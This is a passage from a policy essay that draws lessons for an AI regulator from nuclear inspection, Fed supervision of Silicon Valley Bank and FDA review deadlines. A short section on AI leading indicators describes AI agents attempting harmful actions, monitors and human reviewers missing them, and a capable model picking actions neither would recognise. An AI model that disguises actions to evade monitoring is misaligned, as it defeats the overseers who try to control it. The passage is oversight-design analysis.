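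The NRC also became less independent. An executive order in February 2025 required independent agencies to send their significant rules to the White House for review. In June the president dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said he was fired without cause.

In March 2026, the commissioners approved most of their staff's plan to change inspections. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) outlines the plan. Routine inspection of a typical site falls by 38%, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245, though the resident inspectors stay. The staff wanted to replace the existing engineering inspections, which averaged 280 hours a year, with a single 175-hour inspection every year. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records that the commissioners made it every three years instead, or about 58 hours a year. The plan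 also reduces the hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion. In a separate decision, the commissioners agreed that by 2028 plant owners will run the security drills that the NRC now leads, while the NRC observes (*NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, Nuclear News, 2026).

The threshold for recording a finding has gone up too. Inspectors will generally treat a fault in safety equipment as more than minor only if it has had an actual impact, such as disabling the equipment. Owners must still fix minor faults, and the old criteria were vague enough that inspectors in different regions applied them differently. But people dismissed the early signs at Davis-Besse because nothing had stopped working.

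Reformers argue that a regulator will demand too much safety if people blame it for accidents but not for power stations that nobody builds. An official who approves a bad reactor may have to explain himself to Congress. If he delays a good one for five years, people breathe smoke from a coal plant in the meantime, and no one traces their illnesses to him. The US drug regulator faces the same imbalance between errors of approval and errors of delay. The Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026) proposes ending mandatory hearings and reconsidering the rule that radiation doses be "as low as reasonably achievable".

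They also have data showing that the yearly number of accident precursors, which are events or faults that noticeably raise the risk of core damage, fell by about 60% between 2000 and 2024. Unplanned shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the early 2000s. *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* concludes that better performance warrants less oversight.

The argument about blame is convincing for licensing new reactors but less so for inspecting old ones, because their owners lose money every day a reactor stands idle, and they complain. At Davis-Besse the NRC drafted the order and then backed down, which is hard to explain if officials fear only accidents. The data are encouraging, but they don't show how much of the improvement would last with fewer inspections. King concedes that nobody can use these trends to calculate how many inspection hours are needed.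 The staff's own list of drawbacks includes missing hidden faults and recognising early signs of decline too late.

The NRC has promised to review the changes, and it can restore inspections if safety gets worse. Unplanned shutdowns will still be easy to count, but a fall in recorded findings will be weak evidence of better safety, because the NRC has raised the threshold for recording them and sends fewer inspectors. It could have learned more by cutting inspection hours first at a randomly chosen half of its sites and comparing equipment failures there with failures at the rest.

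Crowell voted for most of the plan but recalled one lesson of Three Mile Island, that the NRC had been too preoccupied with licensing new plants to watch existing ones. The commissioners' decision refers to a shift of resources "from oversight to licensing". In a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, asked the NRC what measurements would lead it to restore a requirement it had dropped.

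### Could AI have leading indicators?

The NRC's colour ratings depend on an agreed account of how a reactor accident happens. Engineers may dispute the chance that a valve sticks, but they agree that a core melts if it loses cooling, and they have decades of records on valves. AI researchers don't agree on how a catastrophe would unfold. Their failure data also go out of date quickly, because a new AI model may behave differently from earlier ones, while a new valve behaves much like an old one.

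A regulator could still begin with a short chain. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer's agents attempt something seriously harmful 100 times a year, that automatic monitoring misses 1 attempt in 50, and that human reviewers miss 1 in 100 of the rest:

100 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 0.02 a year

That is one disaster in 50 years. The developer could estimate each number within months by counting attempts and planting test cases. But multiplying the numbers is valid only if attempts that get past the monitor are no harder for a person to spot than other attempts. If they are well disguised and reviewers miss 1 in 4 of them, the estimate rises to one disaster every two years. Nuclear engineers have a similar problem when one flood disables two pumps. A capable model could make the problem worse by choosing actions that neither the monitor nor the reviewer would recognise.

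The first data would come from near misses, such as AISI's incident of July 2026, in which only a software maintainer's refusal kept the malicious code out. Other useful measures would be the number of harmful actions that a monitor blocked, the hours with monitoring switched off, and the time between an agent's action and its discovery. Developers should report totals per million hours of agent activity, much as nuclear plants report shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. Otherwise, a company's figures will rise merely because it has more customers.

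Nobody yet knows what rate should count as white or red. The Davis-Besse case suggests watching for changes from each developer's normal rate as well as setting a common limit. A new model will change that normal rate, so the regulator would need figures from before and after each release. It would also have to check the figures itself, and fine companies for hiding near misses but not for having them. Some proposals to supervise developers would allow resident inspectors at AI companies, who could check the figures there. They would need regular briefings on what had gone wrong at other companies. Otherwise an inspector could see a warning sign, like the rust on the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, and assume that somebody was going to deal with it.

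## Bank supervisors: broad discretion and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Resident inspectors at an AI company would need access to its internal documents and some power to act on what they found. Bank supervisors already have both. Supervision means oversight by officials with broad access to a firm's private information and discretion over what to do about it. Several American agencies supervise banks, including the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the country's central bank. The Fed has a Board in Washington and twelve regional Reserve Banks, whose examiners do most of the daily supervision.

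### How supervision works

The Fed assigns a dedicated team to each bank with assets of $100 billion or more. In 2014 the teams at the eight largest banks had 15 to 20 people each. The teams read the bank's internal risk reports, some of which arrive daily, and meet its managers regularly. Examiners can ask questions that wouldn't fit on a standard form, such as how an executive became comfortable with a particular decision.

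Besides this continuous monitoring, examiners study single subjects in more depth, such as whether the bank could survive a rush of withdrawals. In a horizontal examination, they ask several banks the same questions and compare the answers.

Supervisors then rate the bank, normally once a year. The main American scheme, CAMELS, covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to pay out cash when it is due) and sensitivity to market risk. Supervisors score each from 1 (best) to 5 and give the bank an overall score on the same scale. The ratings are confidential, but they help determine what a bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may merge or open branches (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013, *Inconsistent Regulators*).

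When examiners find a fault, they usually send the bank a private warning called a "matter requiring attention", or a more urgent version that demands immediate attention. The Fed calls both kinds supervisory findings. The bank writes a plan to fix the fault, and supervisors approve it and track its progress. If the bank is slow, supervisors can escalate to a private agreement called a memorandum of understanding, and then to public orders, fines or limits on growth and dividends.

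Much of bank supervisors' work concerns how a bank manages its risks rather than the risks themselves. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) say that both what supervisors do and its effects are inherently difficult to quantify. That description is close to Wilson's definition of a coping agency.

### The proposal for AI developers

Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should supervise AI companies in a similar way. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Developers would regularly report their activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information and sit in on internal meetings. At first they might mostly pass good safety practices from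 one developer to the others. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

Wills favors supervision mainly because nobody yet knows which detailed rules to write. Supervision would let a government build expertise first and tighten its demands later. It would also show officials how companies use unreleased models, which an agency that only tests new products would miss.

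His 2025 paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, recommends supervising an industry only if three conditions hold: no other approach can achieve the goal, the goal matters enough to justify the risks of discretion, and supervision could achieve it. The last condition is the hardest to establish for AI. Bank supervisors, by contrast, have seen many banks fail and know roughly how it happens.

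In a later version of the argument, supervision should also be continuous and dedicated. Danger can arise between releases, for example when a company uses an unreleased model in the company's own research, so an examination tied to a launch may come too late. A team that follows one company for years can also learn how its systems and managers work. This is expensive, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. The team doesn't have to work in the company's offices, and British bank supervisors mostly don't.

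Advocates also claim that unpredictable questions are harder to game than fixed reports. Suppose a developer properly follows only 80 of the 100 safety practices worth checking. If a standard report covers the same ten every year, the developer can make sure those ten are among the 80 and pass every time. If supervisors pick ten at random, the chance that the developer properly follows all ten is just under 10%.

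The claim is sound if examiners recognise a bad answer and act on it, but the failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in 2023 casts doubt on both assumptions.

### What supervisors saw at Silicon Valley Bank

SVB served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. Most of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of their money into securities that lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it was selling some of these securities and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. California's bank regulator closed SVB that morning.

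The Fed published a review seven weeks after SVB failed, along with many papers it would normally have kept secret. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) says the reviewers were Fed staff who had not directly supervised SVB, and warns that they wrote quickly and with hindsight.

They found that supervision was light while SVB was growing fastest. Examiners' hours fell between 2017 and 2019. A single examiner might have two or three weeks to cover interest rates and investments, and sometimes liquidity as well. Supervisors gave SVB the top score for liquidity every year from 2017 to 2021.

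A larger team of supervisors took over in 2021, after SVB passed $100 billion in assets. The team's first liquidity examination led to six findings that November. Among other faults, SVB's main stress test, a simulation of a crisis, assumed that trouble would develop gradually. In May 2022 the team issued three urgent findings, on the board of directors, risk management and internal audit.

Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* reports that SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. According to the Federal Reserve's list of these findings, 13 concerned computer systems, data or information security. Six concerned liquidity and one interest rates, the two risks that brought SVB down. The number of findings alone would have made the supervisors look diligent.

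SVB's managers, meanwhile, changed the assumptions behind the bank's risk measures in ways that made it look safer. In April 2022 they assumed that deposits would stay longer, which made the risk from interest rates look smaller. In August the bank's own stress test showed it about $18 billion short of what it would need to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. In October managers changed some assumptions, which cut the requirement by about $13 billion without raising any cash. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* records that supervisors knew about the October changes and planned to assess them in 2023. Their access let them see the bank gaming its own measure, but they didn't stop it.

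### Why they did not act sooner

| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | SVB managed its liquidity badly | Sent six findings and postponed the annual rating |
| May 2022 | The board, risk management and internal audit were all weak | Sent three urgent findings and lowered the overall rating in August |
| August and September 2022 | Stress tests showed shortfalls of $18 billion over 30 days and $23 billion over 90 | Continued to call the liquidity buffer sufficient |
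| November 2022 | SVB's model had predicted rising income while income fell | Sent one ordinary finding and planned another downgrade |
| December 2022 | Clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year | Sent senior officials a memo |

When SVB failed, the downgrade letter was unsent and a memorandum of understanding, planned since August, was still a draft.

Supervisors held back partly because they believed they needed more proof. Staff told the reviewers that from about 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of evidence. No written policy required this. Staff picked up the expectation from internal discussions and from what happened to other cases. In 2021 they told SVB to expect a memorandum of understanding about its computer systems, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

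Supervisors also gave too much weight to the old rating. The new team considered a downgrade in late 2021, but its predecessors had rated SVB satisfactory only months before, so officials decided to collect more evidence first. SVB was also profitable, and supervisors counted its lack of losses in its favour. This was a mistake because, as section 1 explains, a period without losses is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

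Too many people had to agree on the draft memorandum, which circulated among the San Francisco Fed, the Board's supervisors and lawyers, and the Californian regulator. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* describes the whole supervisory approach as "too deliberative" and consensus-driven.

Staff at the Federal Reserve Board, who grade each Reserve Bank's supervision, did not notice the problem either. For 2022 they rated San Francisco's work on large banks "Strong" and praised the SVB team's "superior ability". They had taken part in the decisions about SVB, so they were partly grading their own work.

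Supervisors saw that SVB was badly managed, but did not conclude that it might soon collapse. Somebody has to judge how serious a fault is before acting on it, and at SVB that judgement was wrong for most of 2022. More courage would have helped with the memorandum, but not with an examiner's mistaken belief that the bank had enough cash.

An AI regulator could at least limit the delay. For example, an urgent finding left open for twelve months could automatically lead to a formal order unless a named official signed a written reason for waiting. At SVB, this rule would have forced a decision on the urgent liquidity findings in November 2022, four months before the run. But examiners who wanted to avoid a confrontation might stop calling findings urgent. An order also might not have saved SVB, since the reviewers thought the bank might have failed even under stricter requirements.

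### Does supervision make banks safer?

One bank's failure shows little about supervision in general. Comparing banks that get more supervision with banks that get less doesn't help much either, because supervisors spend the most time on the riskiest banks.

Hirtle and colleagues got around this problem by comparing similar banks in different Federal Reserve districts. Each Reserve Bank gives extra attention to the largest banks in its own district, so a mid-sized bank may receive more attention in a district of small banks than a very similar bank receives in a district of much larger ones. The researchers confirmed this difference using records of examiners' hours, then matched banks that received more attention with banks that received less, based on size, complexity, lines of business and other characteristics.

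Bad loans made up a 15% to 25% smaller share of lending at the banks that received more attention. The researchers also estimate that 20% more supervisory hours was associated with a 9% to 10% fall in the volatility of earnings, which improved a bank's safety as much as raising its capital ratio by 1.5 to 2 percentage points would. They found no significant loss of profit or growth.

This is good evidence, though not conclusive. The largest bank in a district may be more careful because it has a more valuable business to protect. The researchers worked for the New York Fed, which supervises banks itself. Because large banks seldom fail, the researchers measured bad loans and volatility as proxies for the risk of failure.

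Byambaa, Hirtle and Kovner (2020) report that the differences between closely supervised banks and their peers arise mainly in recessions. An evaluation that covered only good years could easily miss the benefit and conclude that the extra supervision was a waste of money.

### When two examiners rate the same bank

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether supervisors apply the same rules in the same way. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state examiners have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months, because Congress wanted to spare the banks two examinations a year. The turns follow a fixed schedule and don't depend on a bank's condition, so a systematic difference between federal and state ratings must come from the examiners.

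Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

In this case, the more lenient examiners seem to have been wrong more often. Banks failed at higher rates in states where the gap was large, and a wide gap at a particular bank predicted later trouble there. A weak local economy could explain some of this, since it might both cause banks to fail and make state officials reluctant to be strict. Local unemployment was the best predictor of leniency, though shortages of money and skilled staff also mattered. A government that relies on AI companies for jobs and investment could put similar pressure on its regulator to be lenient.

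Banks also reported more bad loans and higher capital under federal examiners, and some of these changes began as a federal examination approached. The researchers call this window-dressing. It supports the argument for unpredictable questions, since these banks knew roughly when the tougher examiner would arrive.

The study shows that different agencies are inconsistent, but not that individual supervisors grow softer over time. Testing for that would require following the same examiners at one bank for years, which nobody did.

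### Capture and its remedies

Capture can be material or cultural. In material capture, an examiner goes easy on a firm because she hopes to get something from it, typically a well-paid job. In cultural capture, she comes to share the view of the firm's staff about what is reasonable, because she has spent years in meetings with them and likes and respects them. Dedicated supervision makes both more likely, because it puts the same people together for years and keeps most of their decisions secret. Wills thinks the danger is greatest where firms can pay far more than the government, as AI companies can.

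Agencies can rotate examiners between firms, perhaps every five years. SVB's change of examiners in 2021 shows the benefit, although it happened only because the bank had grown. The new team found six weaknesses in an area that the old team had given the top score, but hesitated to contradict the old rating. An AI regulator should therefore have an incoming team record its own rating before it sees the previous one. The drawback of rotation is that if a team needs a year to understand a company, it spends a fifth of each five-year rotation learning.

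A cooling-off period bars supervisors from working for a firm they supervised until some years after they leave. It addresses only material capture. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that such job moves explained state examiners' leniency, but most of the banks they studied were small and could not offer salaries close to an AI company's. The rule would probably do more good in AI, but it would also put off recruits, since a researcher might not join a regulator if she couldn't return to industry for three years. The agency could pay her for part of that time.

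Cross-firm reviews counter cultural capture by showing examiners that other companies do things differently. SVB took part in the Fed's horizontal liquidity review for the first time in 2023. Reviewers had provisionally decided that its stress test was inadequate and warranted an urgent finding, but the bank failed before they finished. There are so few frontier developers that an AI regulator could review all of them at once. It would also need its own standard, because every developer might have the same weakness.

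Another remedy is to give several agencies overlapping authority, so that a firm would have to capture all of them. Whether this helps depends on whether each agency can act alone. Suppose each of two agencies has a 60% chance of recognising a serious problem, independently of the other. If either can intervene, the chance of action is 1 − 0.4² = 84%. If both must agree, it is 0.6² = 36%, lower than the 60% chance with one agency. Letting either agency intervene also produces more false alarms, and it helps less if both rely on the same information. Agarwal and colleagues cite the 2008 collapse of Washington Mutual, the largest bank failure in American history, which congressional investigators blamed largely on delays caused by inconsistent oversight from two agencies.

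None of this protects examiners from their own superiors. Senators have asked the Fed's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, about reports that she may have pressured or removed examiners after bank executives complained, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership*. If examiners come to expect complaints to have this effect, a company can influence them without offering anyone a job.

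### Narrowing supervisors' discretion

Bowman has changed how the Fed supervises banks. The Fed released new principles for examiners in November 2025, and its heads of supervision tightened them the following April. Guynn and Williams (2026), in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, make several changes that bear on SVB:

- Examiners may issue a warning on safety grounds only if a fault has done significant financial harm or creates "a significant probability of significant harm". They can raise lesser faults as suggestions, which the bank may ignore.
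- Once a bank's internal auditors confirm that it has fixed a fault, examiners should normally accept this without checking for themselves.
- Horizontal reviews of the larger banks need a senior official's decision that the benefits outweigh the costs.
- The score for management may not count for more than the other scores in the overall rating.

The statement also invites banks to report examiners who don't comply. Two other federal regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, put similar limits on warnings into a binding rule that took effect on 2 November 2026. The Fed did not join them, but Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) notes that the Fed's guidance sets comparable standards.

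Supporters of the changes also cite SVB. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that supervisors had concentrated on compliance processes and immaterial risks, and had failed to enforce the liquidity standards that mattered. The list of 31 findings partly supports this argument. The American Action Forum adds that informal warnings often work as orders, although no law or published rule requires what supervisors ask for in them. A clear threshold would give banks a basis for appeal. The results from rotating examiners also support their case, since examiners disagreed most about management.

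Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor and still a Fed governor, has led the opposition. He warned that examiners will find it harder to act before risks build up (reported in Ryser, *Fed's Oversight Cuts Present Risks To America-Barr*). He also objected to a plan to cut the Fed's supervision staff by 30% by the end of 2026, saying that the capacity now "being gutted" had taken nearly a decade to build after the 2008 financial crisis (quoted in Reg Report's *Fed’s Barr warns of ‘real dangers’ from weakened bank supervision* (2025)).

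Critics of the binding rule argued that weak procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble. The two agencies replied in the Federal Register (2026) that this did not match their experience. SVB is a fairly clear counterexample to the agencies' claim, since examiners criticised its stress tests in November 2021, when its finances looked strong, and the shortfalls appeared the following summer.

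The new principles would have allowed strong warnings to SVB in late 2022, because a large outflow of cash within a short time is one of the Fed's tests for significant harm. The warnings of November 2021 would have been harder to justify, since deposits had been growing fast. The downgrade of August 2022 might not have happened. Supervisors scored SVB 3 for management and 2 for everything else, and lowered its overall rating to 3. If management had counted for no more than each of the other five scores, the overall rating would probably have stayed at 2.

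How much proof to demand should depend on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose an unnecessary warning costs 1 unit and a missed danger costs 20. With a probability *p* that the danger is real, a warning is worthwhile when

20*p* > 1 − *p*, so *p* > 1/21, or about 5%

The Fed has not said what probability counts as "significant". If cautious examiners take it to mean more likely than not, they will not warn about any danger with a probability between 5% and 50%. For an AI disaster, missing the danger could do far more than 20 times the harm of a needless warning, so the right threshold could be even lower than 5%. This favors letting supervisors issue private warnings easily and on modest evidence, while requiring stronger proof before they can block a release.

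The dispute over SVB continues. In March 2026 Bowman announced an outside review and called the collapse "a failure of supervision and a failure of bank management" (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*). The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* justifies the new inquiry by describing the first as internal, hurried and limited in scope. Barr led the first inquiry, which partly blamed the looser approach adopted under his predecessor, Randal Quarles. In a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators objected that the firm Bowman had hired appeared to have close ties to Quarles, and that Bowman had voted for his 2019 changes.

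SVB's failure was obvious, but officials still disagree about whether its supervisors had too much discretion or too little support for using it. A government setting up an AI regulator should decide in advance who will investigate the regulator's failures, and choose people who had no part in designing its rules.

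## The US drug regulator: reputation, deadlines and invisible errors

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a blunter power than bank supervisors, who work mostly through private warnings. No company may sell a new medicine in the United States until the FDA approves it. The agency's reviewers study the company's trial results and decide whether the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks.

The US drug regulator can approve a drug that harms people, or delay or refuse one that would have helped. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, says strict standards also lead companies to develop fewer drugs, so fewer new ones appear in later years.

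A patient injured by a bad drug has a name, a doctor and perhaps a lawyer. A patient who dies while a useful drug awaits approval dies of the disease, and nobody blames the FDA. This difference can distort decisions even if officials are honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that approving a harmful drug costs 9 units and delaying a useful one costs 1. If *p* is the probability that the drug is harmful, approval is the better choice when

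9*p* < 1 − *p*, so *p* < 10%

Now suppose that the official is blamed for every harmful approval but for only one harmful delay in ten. To minimise blame, she will approve only when 9*p* < 0.1(1 − *p*), which means *p* is below about 1%. If the public instead notices every harmful delay and only one harmful approval in ten, she will approve whenever *p* is below about 53%.

Both pressures exist at the FDA. In the 1980s, people with AIDS knew they were dying and knew which drugs were awaiting approval. They organised, which made the victims of delay visible. The harm from a bad approval can also stay hidden for a while. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, point out that anyone can count approvals immediately, while a drug's side effects may take years to emerge.

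As section 1 explained, an AI regulator will hear about delays from developers but not from the people it protects, so delay will nearly always be its visible error, especially if customers can see people in other countries using the model. The regulator's officials would tend towards the 53% end of the example in quiet years and towards the 1% end after a catastrophe, even though the actual harm from each error had not changed. Some victims of delay would stay invisible even then, such as patients who would have benefited from a medicine the model helped to discover.

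### Thalidomide and the agency's audiences

The FDA's most famous success was its refusal to approve thalidomide. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the drug, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the application, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more. In Europe and Australia, thousands of children whose mothers had taken the drug were born with irreversible defects.

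Americans could see what they had escaped because other countries had approved the same drug, but somebody still had to tell them. A former FDA employee's essay in Asterisk recounts how a Senate subcommittee leaked Kelsey's story to *The Washington Post* in July 1962, when a bill to strengthen the agency was stalling. President Kennedy gave her a medal in August. By October Congress had passed the law, which let the FDA demand proof that a drug is effective as well as safe.

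In *Reputation and Power*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that this kind of reputation has been the main source of the FDA's power. An agency has several audiences, including the public, legislators, courts, scientists, patients and the companies it regulates, and each judges it on different things. In the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), Carpenter calls Kelsey's refusal the "most vivid event" in building the agency's reputation.

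A reputation for competence gives an agency power. Legislators grant it new authority. Courts defer to it, so companies see little point in fighting it and start asking what it wants before they design their trials. This is how the FDA gained what Carpenter calls conceptual power, the ability to define the terms that everyone else uses. It settled what "efficacy" meant and made phased trials standard, and other countries copied its system.

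*Drug Kingpin*, a review of Carpenter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, admires the history but finds it less useful for understanding why regulators act as they do. The criticism has some merit. An agency that refuses a drug may be protecting its reputation with the public, while one that approves it may be protecting its reputation with patients. Since a theory based on reputation can explain either decision afterwards, it needs to specify beforehand which audience will prevail. The theory is still useful to an agency's designers because it leads them to ask who can see each part of the agency's work.

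An AI regulator can't count on harm abroad to prove it right, as happened for Frances Kelsey after she withheld US approval of thalidomide. Developers often release a model in many countries at once, which leaves no countries that refused it to compare with those that approved it. A serious failure may also cross borders and harm a country that had refused the model.

### Competence, procedure and moral purpose

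An agency can have a reputation for competence, fair procedure or moral purpose, and each kind of reputation helps the agency in a different way when nobody can see its results.

Experts can judge an agency's competence from its methods. A statistician can check whether the FDA's reviewers ask for a properly randomised trial, even though she can't see how many lives the agency saved last year. Her respect then reassures legislators who couldn't tell a good trial from a bad one. AISI's published testing tools could earn Britain the same kind of trust. But because so many AI experts work for AI companies, the industry would have a large say in whether the regulator looks competent.

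Fair procedure gives people who lose a reason to accept the decision. In 1982, according to Asterisk's essay, the biotechnology company Genentech failed to ask the FDA whether its measures of success in a trial would be acceptable, and was surprised by the rejection. The agency now meets companies beforehand and publishes detailed explanations of the evidence it expects. A refused company can check whether reviewers applied the published standard and treated its rivals the same way. But an agency could follow such a procedure and still approve bad drugs. This limitation matters for the EU AI Office, which relies heavily on procedure.

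Moral reputation concerns whom the agency is trying to protect. The AIDS activists' main complaint was that the FDA was letting people die for the sake of its rules, not that its scientists lacked skill or broke those rules. Carpenter believes such attacks changed the FDA's behaviour far more than economists' complaints about slow approval did. The agency let patients with no alternative take experimental drugs and accepted evidence that could be gathered faster. People may forgive an official's mistake if they believe she made it while trying to protect them.

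Strengthening one kind of reputation can weaken another. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees that help fund its reviews. The fees paid for more staff and sped up decisions, but they also made people suspect that the agency worked for the industry.

### What review deadlines did

In return for the fees, the FDA agreed to decide 90% of applications by a deadline. The deadline for standard drugs was 12 months at first and 10 months after a change in 1997. For priority drugs, which promised a significant improvement over existing treatments, it was six months. The programme shortened reviews. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

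The deadline also gave reviewers a strong reason to hurry in the last weeks and much less reason once it had passed, because a review that finished a day late missed the target just as much as one that finished a year late. Everyone could see a missed deadline, and the agency risked losing fee income over it, while the harm from a poor decision was uncertain and might take years to appear.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) studied the effects in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A larger follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), tracked the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. The researchers calculated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug in each month of its review, given that it hadn't already done so. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug was about eight times as likely to be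 approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. Before there were deadlines, approval in the sixth month had been relatively unlikely.

Standard drugs provide even better evidence that deadlines affect when drugs are approved. Approvals peaked in month 12 when the deadline was 12 months, then in month 10 after the deadline changed to 10 months, a shift that is hard to explain medically.

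### The dispute over the safety figures

The 2008 study also reported that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. Of these drugs, 14% either received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3% of the others.

The FDA replied that it could not reproduce these numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* quotes a deputy director, Douglas Throckmorton, as saying that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. In the study's corrected data, only 88 of 314 drugs (28%) fell into that group, so the two sides evidently disagreed even about which drugs belonged in it.

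Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had also missed many. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected rates for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005 were 15% for the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% for the other 226.

Those percentages correspond to about 13 drugs and 11 drugs. The gap of 10 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the result depends on very few drugs. If five of the 13 were misclassified, the rates would be 9% and 5%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The argument over four or five warnings therefore mattered to the result.

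The 2012 study examined 337 drugs. The odds of a later black box warning were about 3.3 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were about 6.9 times as high. The association remained when the researchers made a further comparison with drugs approved at the same stage of review before the deadlines existed. They made this comparison because difficult cases might both take reviewers right up to the deadline and cause more trouble later. They also found signs, in records of advisory committee meetings, that deadlines cut short the final discussions, which settle a drug's warnings and how to manage its risks.

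In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected for both, the link between time limits and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. As an FDA economist who had also answered the 2008 study, Nardinelli had a stake in the agency's record, much as Carpenter had a stake in his own finding.

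Cohen and colleagues provide evidence that doesn't depend on the disputed classification. They looked at approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, and found that 18.6% came in December, when an even spread would give 8.3%. Drugs approved just before the end of a year, the end of a month or a national holiday had significantly more adverse effects, including deaths. These drugs were no more complex or novel than others. For the American drugs with known application dates, companies didn't seem to have timed their applications to get a December decision, so regulators apparently wanted to finish pending work before the new year.

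The December surge was larger in years when a regulator had approved few drugs in the earlier months. As far as the researchers knew, no country formally judged its regulators on their year-end totals. Officials appear to have tried to raise these totals simply because people could see them, though nobody had ordered them to. In this respect, the case differs a little from OSHA's citations and the usual story of Goodhart's law.

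There is very strong evidence that deadlines shift the timing of approvals, and reasonable but contested evidence that hurried approvals are less safe. This doesn't settle whether deadlines did more harm than good, because useful drugs also reached patients earlier. Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed review causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but acknowledge that they couldn't measure the benefits to patients who took the drugs. In either case, they argue, a regulator that is generally too cautious should relax its standard for all drugs, not only for those under review in late December.

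An AI regulator will need some time limit, since a company can't plan around a review that might never end. If the regulator reported its average review time instead of the share of reviews finished on time, each extra day would count the same before and after the limit. Examiners could also record which questions were still open when they approved a model. The regulator could focus its back-checks on decisions made near the limit, especially in busy months. Cohen and colleagues propose something similar, a "holding tank" where some drugs approved in a rush would wait for another review before final clearance.

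### Losing a reputation

The share of Americans who thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006. Between those years, the agency was slow to act on evidence that Vioxx, a popular painkiller, caused heart attacks and strokes. Asterisk's essay reports these figures, and its author, who joined the FDA in 2008, remembers colleagues working to regain the public's trust.

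The approval of Aduhelm, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, did a different sort of damage. Its maker, Biogen, had stopped two large trials early because they seemed likely to fail, and a later analysis found a benefit in only one of them. The FDA's outside advisers overwhelmingly judged the evidence inadequate, but the agency approved the drug in June 2021. It relied on brain scans showing that Aduhelm removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the disease, and reasoned that removing it was likely to slow patients' decline. Three of the advisers resigned in protest. Medicare, the federal insurer for older Americans, declined to cover the drug for most patients, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024.

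Patients cared about keeping their memory and independence, and amyloid was a proxy for these. The FDA uses many proxies, such as tumour size in cancer, because they show results sooner than deaths do. In approving Aduhelm, the agency responded to patients and families who wanted something to try, but lost the confidence of many scientists who doubted that lower amyloid meant much benefit to patients. Overruling its advisers also made consulting them look like a formality.

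A good result doesn't guarantee a good reputation. The FDA helped safe and effective COVID vaccines reach the public in record time, and its reputation then suffered one of its sharpest falls. Asterisk's author thinks the modern agency is far better than the one the world admired in the 1970s, and blames the decline in its reputation on a general collapse of trust in institutions. Others blame the FDA's own mistakes. Its reputation had already dropped by 2006, well before the arguments over COVID, which favours the second view for that period. But the FDA's mistakes don't easily explain the reaction to the vaccines.

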